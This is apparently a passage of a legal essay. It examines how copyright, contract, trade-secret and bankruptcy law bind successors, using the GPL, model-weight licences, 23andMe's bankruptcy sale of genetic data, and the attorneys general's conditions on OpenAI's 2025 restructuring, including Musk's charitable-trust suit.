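A copyright owner has a claim against a stranger who copies their program, unlike Nvidia when a stranger buys a used server. Since the late 1980s, programmers have used this right to make restrictions follow software from one user to the next. The best-known example is the GNU General Public Licence, or GPL, which the programmer Richard Stallman developed with his non-profit, the Free Software Foundation. Thousands of programs use it, including the Linux operating system.

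The GPL lets anyone copy, change and pass on a program. Anyone who distributes a copy or a modified version must include the source code, the text that programmers read and edit, and must offer the result on the same terms. A company therefore can't improve a free program and sell it as a closed product. Programmers call this kind of licence copyleft.

Van Houweling (2007), in *Cultural Environmentalism and the Constructed Commons*, compares the GPL with a conservation easement. The GPL separates the right to copy a program from the right to stop others copying it, just as an easement separates owning land from the right to build on it. In both cases, owners use private property rights to provide something for the public. Van Houweling was not a neutral observer, because she was on the board of Creative Commons, which promotes similar licences for text, photographs and music. She nevertheless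 takes the objections to both easements and the GPL seriously.

### Why the GPL binds a stranger

Suppose a programmer releases a route-planning program under the GPL. A software firm improves it and sells it to a car maker, but leaves out the source code and the licence. The car maker then copies the program into every car it sells. If the GPL were only a chain of contracts, the programmer could sue the software firm but not the car maker, which never agreed to its terms.

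Copyright gives the programmer a claim against the car maker as well. Owning a copy of a program gives no general right to make and distribute more, so the car maker needs the programmer's permission for each car, and the GPL is the only permission on offer. Exhaustion doesn't help the car maker, because it covers the resale of existing copies, not the making of new ones. The car maker must therefore supply the source code or stop copying. Van Houweling concludes that the GPL's obligations in practice run with the software, as an easement runs with the land.

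The GPL does not restrict someone who merely runs a program. American copyright law does not reserve running software to the copyright owner, and it lets the owner of a copy make any further copy needed to run it. Van Houweling criticises the first draft of the GPL's third version, from January 2006, on this ground, because it gave permission to run the program only to people who did not bring certain patent suits. A second draft that July applied this condition only to modified versions, which copyright arguably does cover.

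The GPL also does not bind the copyright owner, whereas an easement binds the farmer who signs it. For instance, the foundation behind a calendar program called Chandler planned to offer it under a commercial licence as well as the GPL. If the programmer in the earlier example sold the copyright to the car maker, the car maker could issue the next version as a closed product, although people who had the old version could go on sharing it. An AI developer that released model weights under a similar licence would restrict its users, but not itself or a company that bought it.

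### A condition and a promise

Even where a copyright exists, breaking a licence term is not always infringement. Courts distinguish a condition, which limits the permission to copy, from a covenant, which is only a promise. A user who breaks a condition copies without permission and so infringes the copyright. If the user breaks only a covenant, the permission remains and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

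The difference mattered in Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed volunteers who wrote software for controlling model trains and gave it away under an open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of their files into a commercial product without the authors' names, copyright notices and account of changes that the licence required. The trial judge treated these requirements as covenants and refused an injunction. On appeal, the Federal Circuit held that they were conditions, because the licence gave permission to copy "provided that" users complied. A contract claim might have been worth very little, since it is hard to show a financial loss on software that costs nothing.

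In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the Ninth Circuit set a limit on this approach. MDY sold a program, or bot, that played the online game World of Warcraft while its user was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned bots in its terms of use and argued that players who used one infringed its copyright. The court held that the ban was a covenant. A breach is infringement only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or altering the work, and using a bot did neither. (MDY lost on a separate claim about evading Blizzard's bot-detection software.)

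The GPL's main terms pass this test because they govern copying and distribution. A rule against using a model for disinformation looks more like the ban on bots. A drafter might instead permit copying the weights only for listed purposes, much as software licences often allow only non-commercial use. A court might accept that as a limit on the permission, or it might treat it as a reworded covenant.

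### Notice and lost flexibility

Software licences raise the same problem of notice as restrictions on used goods. In 1917 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a restriction printed on a plate attached to record players, and doubted that many buyers would read or understand it. Attaching a licence to a digital file is easier, but Van Houweling accepts that people may still overlook or misunderstand it, especially with so many different licences.

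She replies that copyright already prohibits copying, with or without notice. Someone who finds an old photograph has to assume that it is protected, and a licence can only add to what that person may do. One could say the same of land, since a buyer had no right to enter the farm before the sale. But people expect buying land to free them from the law of trespass, whereas nobody expects buying a copy of a novel to give them the right to publish it. She concedes that this argument from expectations is somewhat circular.

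The reply works only for restrictions on acts that copyright already controls. Van Houweling warns that the notice problem gets worse if the GPL applies to programs that contain too little of the original to count as adaptations. It would be worse still for a limit on how people may run a model, because people who lawfully obtain software expect to be able to run it.

The other objection is that a permanent licence may prevent good uses that its author did not foresee. Van Houweling imagines a GPL program that survives only in an obsolete, fragile format. One company would pay to rescue the program, but only if it could sell the result without the source code. The public would gain from the deal, but the company would need permission from every contributor, and some might be impossible to find.

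Again she puts most of the blame on copyright. Without the GPL, the company would need the same permissions and could not choose to distribute the program on the GPL's terms instead. But she admits that these licences can make matters worse, because they encourage many people to work on the same program, and each may own part of the result. Licences that demand identical terms can also prevent anyone from combining two works both meant to be free.

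The Free Software Foundation reduces the first of these problems by asking contributors to its own programs to assign it their copyrights. A single owner can sue more easily and can change the terms if circumstances change. The foundation is therefore much like a land trust, and it too has the power to release a restriction, a power the commissioners misused at Meadowood Ranch.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

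The GPL depends on copyright. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in most cases, which would leave a developer with little to license.

Henderson and Lemley's main argument concerns authorship, since American copyright protects only what a human creates. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office issued guidance on AI output that compared a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user says what to depict and the machine determines how it is depicted. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the individual weights, which may number in the billions. They add that weights are functional, and the Copyright Act excludes processes, systems and methods of operation.

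The best counter-argument is that copyright protects ordinary software even in a form that people can't readily read. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Downloading model weights, like downloading software, makes an exact copy of the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. The distinction is fair, but it makes their case depend mainly on authorship, because object code is also functional and copyright protects it anyway.

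A developer could also claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Copyright can protect a creative selection of material, even if the person who selected it owns none of the items. But most developers collect whatever they can from the web and filter it automatically. The model also rarely resembles the dataset closely enough to count as an adaptation. A team that trained a small model on examples it had chosen by hand might have a better claim.

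Henderson and Lemley consider a more devious approach, where a developer trains a model to memorise the developer's own copyrighted text so that every copy of the weights contains it. They call this technically dubious. It would also undermine developers' defence against authors who say that AI models store their books. A developer probably does own the copyright in the software that runs its model, but users can usually run the same weights with other software.

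The official statements behind this debate mostly address related questions, not whether copyright covers model weights. The 2023 guidance concerned what models produce, not the models themselves. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, agrees that weights fall outside copyright and cites in support Bartz v. Anthropic, a 2025 ruling that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use. But the judge was deciding whether Anthropic had infringed the authors' rights, not whether it held a copyright in its own weights.

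If copyright doesn't cover weights, the GPL's method doesn't work for them. Suppose a developer releases weights under a licence that forbids disinformation. A user reposts the file without the licence, and a propaganda firm downloads it. The firm doesn't need the developer's permission to copy the file, so the developer can't stop it by withdrawing permission. Meta had a similar problem in 2023, when it sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

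### Control by contract

Developers still attach use restrictions to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta prohibit impersonation, privacy violations and many illegal activities. The OpenRAIL licences, including one released with the image generator Stable Diffusion, also require anyone who passes on the model to impose the same restrictions on the recipient. When a federal agency asked about the risks of open weights in 2024, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits.

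A company that runs a model on its own servers can close the account of someone who breaks the rules. OpenAI did this to a developer whose bot imitated a presidential candidate. If the weights were on someone else's computer, the company would have to sue instead. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms.

Such a suit would normally rest on contract. Someone who clicks a box to download Llama from Meta's official site has probably agreed to the terms, but someone who finds a reposted copy may not have. Federal law may also defeat the claim, because the doctrine of copyright pre-emption bars states from creating their own equivalent of copyright, including through contract law.

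Courts disagree about how far that doctrine limits contracts. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit upheld a ban on commercial use of a database that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract creates rights only against the people who make it. In 2022 the Second Circuit refused to let the website Genius use its terms of service to stop Google from copying material that Genius did not own. A federal judge in California went further in 2024 and rejected claims by the social network X over the copying of public posts. Henderson and Lemley expect responsible-use terms to survive more often than bans on competing, because terms such as a rule against impersonation protect something other than control over copying.

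A steward that signed a negotiated contract with a developer would have a stronger claim than a website whose terms few people read. But the Seventh Circuit allowed such contracts because they do not bind strangers, and the steward would want its restriction to do so. The further that restriction followed the weights, the more it would resemble the copyright that Congress withheld.

Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, which can deter honest research and suppress competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit. Having the terms enforced by a steward with a public purpose and no product to sell would address the concern about competition, but not the one about research.

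Many developers avoid the problem by never handing over the weights. McCabe, who negotiated technology contracts for twenty years, describes how they control what a model has learned without claiming to own it. The customer buys access to a service and receives only the immediate output. The contract reserves all other rights to the developer, treats every improvement as part of the service, and bars the customer from copying the model or training a rival on its output. In his example, a vendor uses a bank's fraud records to help improve its detection system, then sells the improved system to the bank's competitors after the contract ends.

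McCabe wants courts to examine such terms more closely when the terms recreate exclusive rights that copyright law deliberately withholds, especially if the customer could not see or value what it was giving up. A steward's contract should raise less doubt about consent, because a developer has a good idea of what its own weights are worth. But the methods McCabe describes protect a developer against its customers, not the public against the developer or its next owner, who would control the same servers.

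### Secret weights and published weights

Trade-secret law gives developers stronger protection while weights remain private. Information qualifies under the federal statute if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. McCabe leaves open whether weights qualify, but a developer that encrypts its weights and gives few employees access would have a good argument that they do.

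Trade secret law can reach a buyer who never promised anything, in much the same way as a restrictive covenant on land. Suppose a developer gives its weights to a cloud company in confidence and for one purpose, and the cloud company secretly sells them to a rival. If the rival knew, or had reason to know, that the cloud company had a duty to keep the weights secret or limit their use, the developer can sue the rival and ask a court to stop the rival from using them. Even a rival that learned of the duty after paying may be liable for later use, although in exceptional cases a court can let it continue in return for a royalty.

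However, the protection belongs to the owner of the secret. If the developer sells the weights and all its rights in them to another company, the buyer becomes the owner and has not acquired them improperly. A steward would therefore need its own interest in the secret. The federal statute's definition of an owner includes someone who holds a licence in the secret, so a steward with a licence to keep a copy of the weights might be able to sue. It would still have to persuade a court that a use its co-owner had approved was improper.

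Trade-secret law also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a rival that trains a similar model from scratch owes the developer nothing. Once the weights are freely available, they are no longer secret and lose their protection, so strangers may use them even if whoever leaked them is still liable.

A developer that deliberately releases its weights immediately gives up their secrecy. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, the developer can then rely only on its contracts with people who accepted its terms. Henderson and Lemley find little help in other laws. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the federal anti-hacking statute has not covered the misuse of something a person was allowed to access. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's safeguards, including by further training, does not violate the federal ban on circumventing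 copyright locks.

### Who may sue

Copyright law has no equivalent of the third-party enforcer that an easement deed can name. In Silvers v. Sony Pictures (2005), the writer Nancey Silvers claimed that the film *Stepmom* copied a television film she had written. The production company that had hired her owned the copyright and kept it, but assigned her its claims against Sony. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not sue, because under the Copyright Act only the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right in the work can do so.

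A developer in California therefore could not keep the copyright in its software and give a steward only the right to sue over it. It would have to transfer an exclusive right, such as the right to distribute the program, or the whole copyright, as contributors to the Free Software Foundation do. A transfer in name only would not be enough. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit threw out suits by Righthaven, a company that had taken assignments of newspaper articles to sue people who copied them, because the newspaper's owner had kept all control over how the articles were used. A steward that took a developer's copyright and immediately licensed everything back could have the same problem.

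Contract law is more flexible, since the steward can sign the agreement and sue the developer in its own name. But the steward normally can't enforce its terms against later users unless they also accept them.

In *Leveraging IP for AI Governance* (2023), Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a way to organise outside enforcement, called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE). Owners of AI models and training data would license them on ethical terms that, like the GPL's, also apply to anything built from them. The owners would assign their enforcement rights to a designated host, which could then act against violations across many models. The host is modelled on patent trolls, companies that collect other people's patents in order to sue, but it would serve the public. It could impose penalties and be lenient with users who reported their own mistakes.

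Pooling enforcement makes sense for the same reason land trusts pool their legal risks through Terrafirma. A university group that releases a model can't monitor thousands of users or pay to sue a large company. But the host would have only the rights its members could give it. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the host would be enforcing contracts against people who may never have agreed to them. Owners of copyrighted works would have to give the host more than the right to sue, at least in the states the Ninth Circuit covers.

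CAITE had no host when it was published, and no major developer is known to have appointed one since. Meta, Google and Stability AI write their own licences and keep the right to enforce them. A company can decline to enforce its own use policy when a suit would be expensive or offend a customer, and it would lose that choice if it gave an independent host the right to sue.

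## 23andMe: promises about data in a bankruptcy sale

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its most valuable asset was the DNA data of about 13 million customers, which it had repeatedly promised to protect. As with model weights, anyone who has the data can copy it. No body like a land trust held a right over the data, so the customers depended on the company's promises, state privacy laws, and whatever terms public officials could get from the buyer.

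### A promise with an exception

23andMe's customers sent in saliva and received reports on their ancestry and health risks. In his 27 June 2025 opinion in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri reviews what the company had told customers about their data. In earlier versions of its privacy statement, the company assured customers that it would not sell their individual data without explicit consent. But in every version since 2007, it had also warned that the data might go to a buyer in a merger or a sale of assets, and said that the privacy statement would then apply to the buyer. In a separate notice for Californians, the company stated in bold type that it did not sell personal information, but it removed that sentence in December 2022.

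In 2023, hackers obtained the data of about 7 million customers, and the resulting legal claims were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances. These customers became its main creditors, so a high price for all customers' data would help to compensate the people whose data the company had failed to protect.

An auction began on 14 May 2025 with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. The drug maker Regeneron won with $256 million. The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, had set up to buy the business. TTAM then offered $305 million, and Regeneron did not top that in a final round on 13 June. By the court hearing a week later, about 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts.

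### The ombudsman's report

More than thirty states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had written in March to ask that any sale preserve the company's privacy commitments.

Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data if a company's privacy policy, on the day it files for bankruptcy, prohibits passing such data to outsiders. The company may sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. Before approving, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, consider the circumstances of the sale, and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

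The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, counted the assurances on the company's website as part of its policy. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reports that he could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with those assurances. He recommended that the company obtain each customer's separate consent before transferring the data. If it did not, he recommended letting the buyer take the data but not use any customer's records until that customer agreed.

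Walsh read the rule more narrowly. He held that only the formal policy in force on the filing date counts, and that 23andMe's policy did not prohibit this sale. He admitted that a company could therefore loosen its policy just before filing for bankruptcy. But he rejected the company's argument that a permissive policy also freed it from state privacy law. He pointed out that this argument would let a bankrupt company ignore a state law against selling customer data to convicted identity thieves.

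Richards also wanted the buyer to accept a duty never to use the data against customers' best interests. Walsh thought this would protect them well but said he could not impose it. "Who would have standing to enforce the duty?" he asked, and suggested that Richards take the idea to Congress and the state legislatures. For conservation easements, legislatures have settled the question of enforcement by defining who may hold an easement and who may sue.

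### Selling the company that holds the data

California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose the sale. Their laws generally require a genetic-testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring genetic data to another person or, in California, to a "third party".

The sale agreement was designed to avoid this: 23andMe would first move the data and the rest of the business into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that the first step needed no consent, because otherwise a company could not rearrange its own departments without asking millions of customers. The second step changed who owned the subsidiary, and the state laws did not mention changes of ownership. The parties could have reached the same result through a reorganisation plan, in which the data would never have left the company, but that would have cost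 perhaps $20 million more, and TTAM's extra privacy promises would not have applied.

Walsh's point about internal reorganisations is sensible, but this subsidiary existed only to be sold. A new owner gained control of the data without the customers' consent, as the states had feared. A restriction triggered by a transfer is easy to avoid if the buyer can acquire the company instead of the asset. An easement avoids this weakness because it limits what anyone may do on the farm, whoever owns the company that holds the title.

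Texas also relied on its statute, which gives each person a property right in their sample and test results, including control over disclosure. Walsh replied that 23andMe was selling only its own interest, so Texans would have the same rights against TTAM as they had against 23andMe. But he held that customers exercise this control by acting, for example by deleting their accounts, and not by staying silent, so their property right did not give them a veto over the sale.

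### What binds the buyer

Some of TTAM's duties come from laws that also applied to 23andMe. In states with genetic-privacy statutes, it must respect customers' rights to delete their data and must get their consent for certain new uses. Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner (2025) wrote to remind Wojcicki that the province's privacy law would cover Albertans' data after the sale.

TTAM accepted other duties in the purchase agreement. According to Walsh and a company announcement by 23andMe (2025), it undertook to:

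- keep the existing privacy policy, and let all customers delete their data or leave research programmes in perpetuity;
- obey privacy laws even where they exempt non-profits;
- share no personal information with insurance companies;
- transfer genetic data in a later bankruptcy or change of control only to a qualified American entity that adopts its privacy policies;
- set up a privacy advisory board and give state attorneys general annual reports on request.

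The first of these overlaps with state law, but it also protects customers who live where no such law exists.

It is less clear who could enforce the promises. The other party to the agreement was 23andMe, which has since sold nearly everything it owned and changed its name to Chrome Holding. The attorneys general are the most likely enforcers, since several negotiated their own terms. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) describes "ongoing state oversight", including a role for his office in checking that TTAM deletes data on request.

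TTAM's non-profit status may last longer than its promises. Observer's *Anne Wojcicki on 23andMe's Second Life* (2026) explains that if TTAM closed, its assets would have to go to another non-profit with a similar mission. The Bankruptcy Code also requires a bankrupt non-profit to follow the ordinary law on transfers by non-profits. But under the structure Walsh approved, the data belongs to TTAM's subsidiary, and a court might not treat that company as a non-profit. The board also doesn't look very independent, since its members include Wojcicki's sister and the head of her family office.

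### The appeals and settlements

California appealed the sale. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reports that in July 2025 a district judge refused to pause the sale and doubted that the state had standing. The Eighth Circuit also refused, and the sale closed that month.

California continued to argue that the sale needed customers' consent, but the district court ruled against the state. In October 2026 the state agreed to drop its further appeal as part of a $6 million settlement, which also covers its claims over the 2023 breach (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026)). The settlement needed court approval when the state announced it. If the court approves it, no federal appeals court will decide in this case whether the subsidiary route complied with the consent laws.

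Other claims over the breach show how little a promise may be worth against a bankrupt company. More than forty attorneys general settled for allowed claims of $150 million, but CoastTV's *23andMe settlement provides millions after 2023 genetic data breach* reports that the estate will pay $18 million of that, or 12 cents on the dollar.

The buyer now calls itself 23andMe Research Institute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *23andMe is back from bankruptcy with a nonprofit moonshot* (2026), the institute is opening its database to researchers, and Wojcicki wants to reach 100 million users.

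### A music store in Indiana

Buyers pay more for a bankrupt company's property if no one else will have a claim on it. Section 363(f) therefore lets a court approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property if at least one of five conditions holds: other law permits such a sale, the interest's holder consents, the price exceeds the value of all the liens on the property, the interest is in genuine dispute, or a court could compel the holder to accept money instead. The rule works well for security interests because a lender wants money and can be paid from the proceeds.

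A restriction on land is different, because its holder usually wants the restriction rather than the money. In the leading case, *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (Flaum, 1994), a recorded covenant allowed only single-storey houses in an Indiana subdivision. Kathleen Hiles got the city's permission in 1976 to build a music store on her lot there. Her neighbours sued and lost, and she finished the building while they appealed. They then won an injunction, and she went bankrupt. Her trustee, who had to raise money for her creditors, found a buyer who would pay well for the lot without the covenant.

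The Seventh Circuit refused to allow that sale. The covenant let the neighbours choose between an injunction and damages, so nobody could force them to accept money. The trustee also could not reject the covenant as an unfinished contract, because the neighbours already had a right to a neighbourhood without shops. Hiles's creditors could have read the covenant in the land records before they lent to her. Removing it would have given the creditors an "undeserved windfall" at the neighbours' expense.

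Other courts have reached similar results. DailyDAC, a publication on bankruptcy, describes a golf course sold free of a long list of interests, including "easements" and "restrictions". The Eighth Circuit still let nearby homeowners enforce an implied covenant that the land remain a golf course. This protection is strong but not absolute. The law firm Holland & Hart calls the survival of recorded covenants a "starting point" and discusses when courts may depart from it.

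Gouveia did not involve a conservation easement, and the court relied partly on the neighbours' ownership of nearby land. A land trust often owns no land nearby, but it can cite the state statute that makes its easement an interest in land anyway. A trustee might argue that condemnation can compel any holder to accept money. The Seventh Circuit did not discuss that argument, which, if accepted, would defeat almost every private restriction on land. The more practical danger is that the land trust consents or fails to object in time, since some courts treat silence after proper notice as consent.

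### Rejecting a contract

Under section 365, a bankrupt company may reject a contract if both sides still have substantial duties to perform. The other party can then claim damages, but it normally shares the available money with the other unsecured creditors.

Rejection does not necessarily undo what the company has already granted. In Mission Product v. Tempnology (2019), a sportswear maker had licensed its trademarks to a distributor, then gone bankrupt and rejected the licence. The US Supreme Court held that rejection breaches a contract but does not cancel it, so the distributor could keep using the trademarks. The Court compared this to leasing out a photocopier. An owner who stops servicing the machine breaches the lease, but is not entitled to take the machine back.

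Congress had already protected licensees of patents, copyrights and trade secrets in 1988, through section 365(n). Licensees can keep their rights for the rest of the contract if they go on paying royalties. They can also enforce a promise of exclusivity, but they cannot make the bankrupt company perform its other promises.

A customer of 23andMe held no such licence. The customer had given the company permission to use data and received promises in return. One could argue that if the permission covered only certain uses, the company never had any wider right to sell. Walsh quoted a line from Mission Product that supports this argument by limiting a bankrupt estate to what the debtor had. But the argument helps only where a buyer needs the customer's permission, usually because a privacy statute requires it.

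### A farm and a database sold on the same day

Suppose a bankrupt company owns the 200-acre farm from the earlier examples, still under its easement, and a database of 500,000 customers' health records. The company promised on its website never to let insurers use the records, but its privacy policy allows it to transfer them in any sale of assets. No state law requires the customers' consent. A trustee sells both assets on the same day.

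A builder offers $2 million for the farm if the court removes the easement. The land trust objects, and it wins if the court follows Gouveia. In that case, a farmer buys the farm for $1.2 million with the easement still in place.

An insurer offers $2 million for the database, and a research hospital that would keep the promise offers $1.2 million. On Walsh's reading, the website promise is not part of the policy, so section 363(b)(1) does not block the sale to the insurer. The trustee rejects the customers' contracts and accepts the insurer's offer. A court values each broken promise at $4, which gives the customers claims totaling $2 million. The company owes its other creditors $18 million.

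| | Sold to the hospital | Sold to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds of both sales | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |
| Total claims | $18 million | $20 million |
| Paid on each dollar of claims | 13.3 cents | 16 cents |
| Paid to the other creditors | $2.4 million | $2.88 million |
| Paid to each customer | nothing | 64 cents |

Ignoring fees, the other creditors gain $480,000 if the trustee breaks the promise. The trustee works for the creditors, so this is a good reason to choose the insurer. The easement lowers the farm's price by the same $800,000, but the company cannot sell the right to build because it does not own that right.

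A judge troubled by the insurer's plans might still make it adopt the website promise as a condition of the sale. The insurer would then be bound, much as TTAM is, and someone would have to watch what it did with the records. The land trust could see a house built by the farmer's successor on its yearly visit and ask a court to have it removed, but 23andMe's customers might never find out that the insurer had passed a copy of the database to another company, and a court order against the insurer would not retrieve the copy.

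## OpenAI: public officials enforce a purpose attached to assets

23andMe was an ordinary company, so the states that opposed its sale had to rely mainly on privacy laws. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity, so it had to use its assets for a stated public purpose. Two state attorneys general could go to court if it did not, and they used that power to negotiate terms when OpenAI reorganised its business in 2025. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued OpenAI, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust.

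### From a charity to a company it controls

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a non-profit corporation in December 2015. They agreed that the charity would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's suit, in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026).

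That lasted a little over three years. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The charity then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. The charity still controlled the subsidiary but would share in the profits only after investors had received more than $250 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and got an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models.

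OpenAI later proposed to end the charity's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere. After both attorneys general pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the charity in control.

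The recapitalisation went ahead in October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a shareholder-owned company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) puts Microsoft's stake at 27%.

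The foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, a special class that lets it appoint the company's whole board. If the company issued 25% more ordinary shares, the foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 20.8% (26% / 1.25), but it would still appoint every director.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's terms are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings announced hers as conditions of her decision not to object. The two sets of terms overlap heavily.

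| Condition | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | As long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares | The foundation, as shareholder |
| The foundation must approve a sale of the company or of material assets, a change to the company's mission, or new shares that carry votes for directors | As long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares | The foundation, as shareholder |
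| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Until an amendment to the company's charter removes it | The foundation, which appoints the directors |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model | No stated end, but California must have advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The committee, under a contract between the foundation and the company |
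| California gets 21 days' notice of certain changes | Until both parties end the agreement in writing | California's attorney general, in a San Francisco court |
| Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes | No stated end | Delaware's attorney general |

Bonta can also take the foundation to court over the first four conditions, because his agreement includes them. But the only parties to the agreement are his office and the foundation, so if the company broke a condition, Bonta would have to press the foundation, which would then have to use its shares or contracts against the company. The agreement names no independent charity that could sue if both parties did nothing, though an easement deed can name one.

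The safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and must receive its safety information. At least one other foundation director had to be off the company's board by late October 2026.

The 21-day rule applies before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta's office can hire experts at the foundation's expense, and a notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed. Bonta is in a better position than Wyoming's attorney general, who learned of the Meadowood release after the county had signed it. But the agreement gives him no express veto. If he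 objected to a sale, he would have about three weeks to study it and would then have to persuade a court to stop it.

The conditions also have gaps. The foundation must approve a sale of material assets, but asset sales are not among the events that require 21 days' notice. If the company sold a set of model weights without selling itself, Bonta's office might not learn of it until a quarterly meeting with the company's executives. A licence might not count as a sale, even if it gave another developer everything it needed to run the model. Both attorneys general describe the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders might have that power too.

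### Musk's claim to a charitable trust

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in 2018, founded a rival developer, xAI, in 2023, and sued in August 2024. He claimed that he had given the money in trust, on the terms that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and that its technology would be open source, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken that trust with Microsoft's help.

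In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. She called whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that she would be inclined to stop the conversion if a trust did exist. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a charity's choice to convert.

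OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing because California law did not let a donor enforce a charitable trust. It added that he had given the money through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a gift and pass it on at the donor's suggestion.

The judge rejected both arguments in January 2026. California's supreme court had ruled in 1964 that people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust may sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005, an appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over the terms of a professorship the donor had endowed. The current restatement of trust law also lists donors among those who may sue. The intermediaries had passed the money to OpenAI as Musk advised, and the judge thought a contrary rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Musk was therefore in the position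 of Paul Lowham, who gave the Meadowood easement, rather than that of the newspaper owner who sued as a member of the public.

Musk still had to prove that his gifts had a specific purpose and so created a trust. OpenAI argued that he had only supported its general work. The judge replied that a donor's purpose can be specific even if the charity already pursues it, as when someone gives a hospital money for medical research. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached his two terms to the gifts.

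The written evidence supported both sides. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a non-profit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure. In November, Brockman wrote privately that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. But Musk himself proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would fund it as a "cash cow".

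### A verdict about dates

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before a nine-person advisory jury, whose findings the judge could accept or reject. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the charitable-trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The trust claim was therefore late if Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021.

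Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk nevertheless said that he did not understand until 2023 how far OpenAI had changed.

Because the jurors found that the claims were filed too late, the verdict form did not require them to decide whether OpenAI had broken a trust. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed, since it depended on the trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. DW reported her saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. That will make an appeal difficult, because appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

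Musk had asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. The judge was already hearing evidence on remedies when the jury finished. According to Schrager, a reporter for the Daily Journal, Musk's expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

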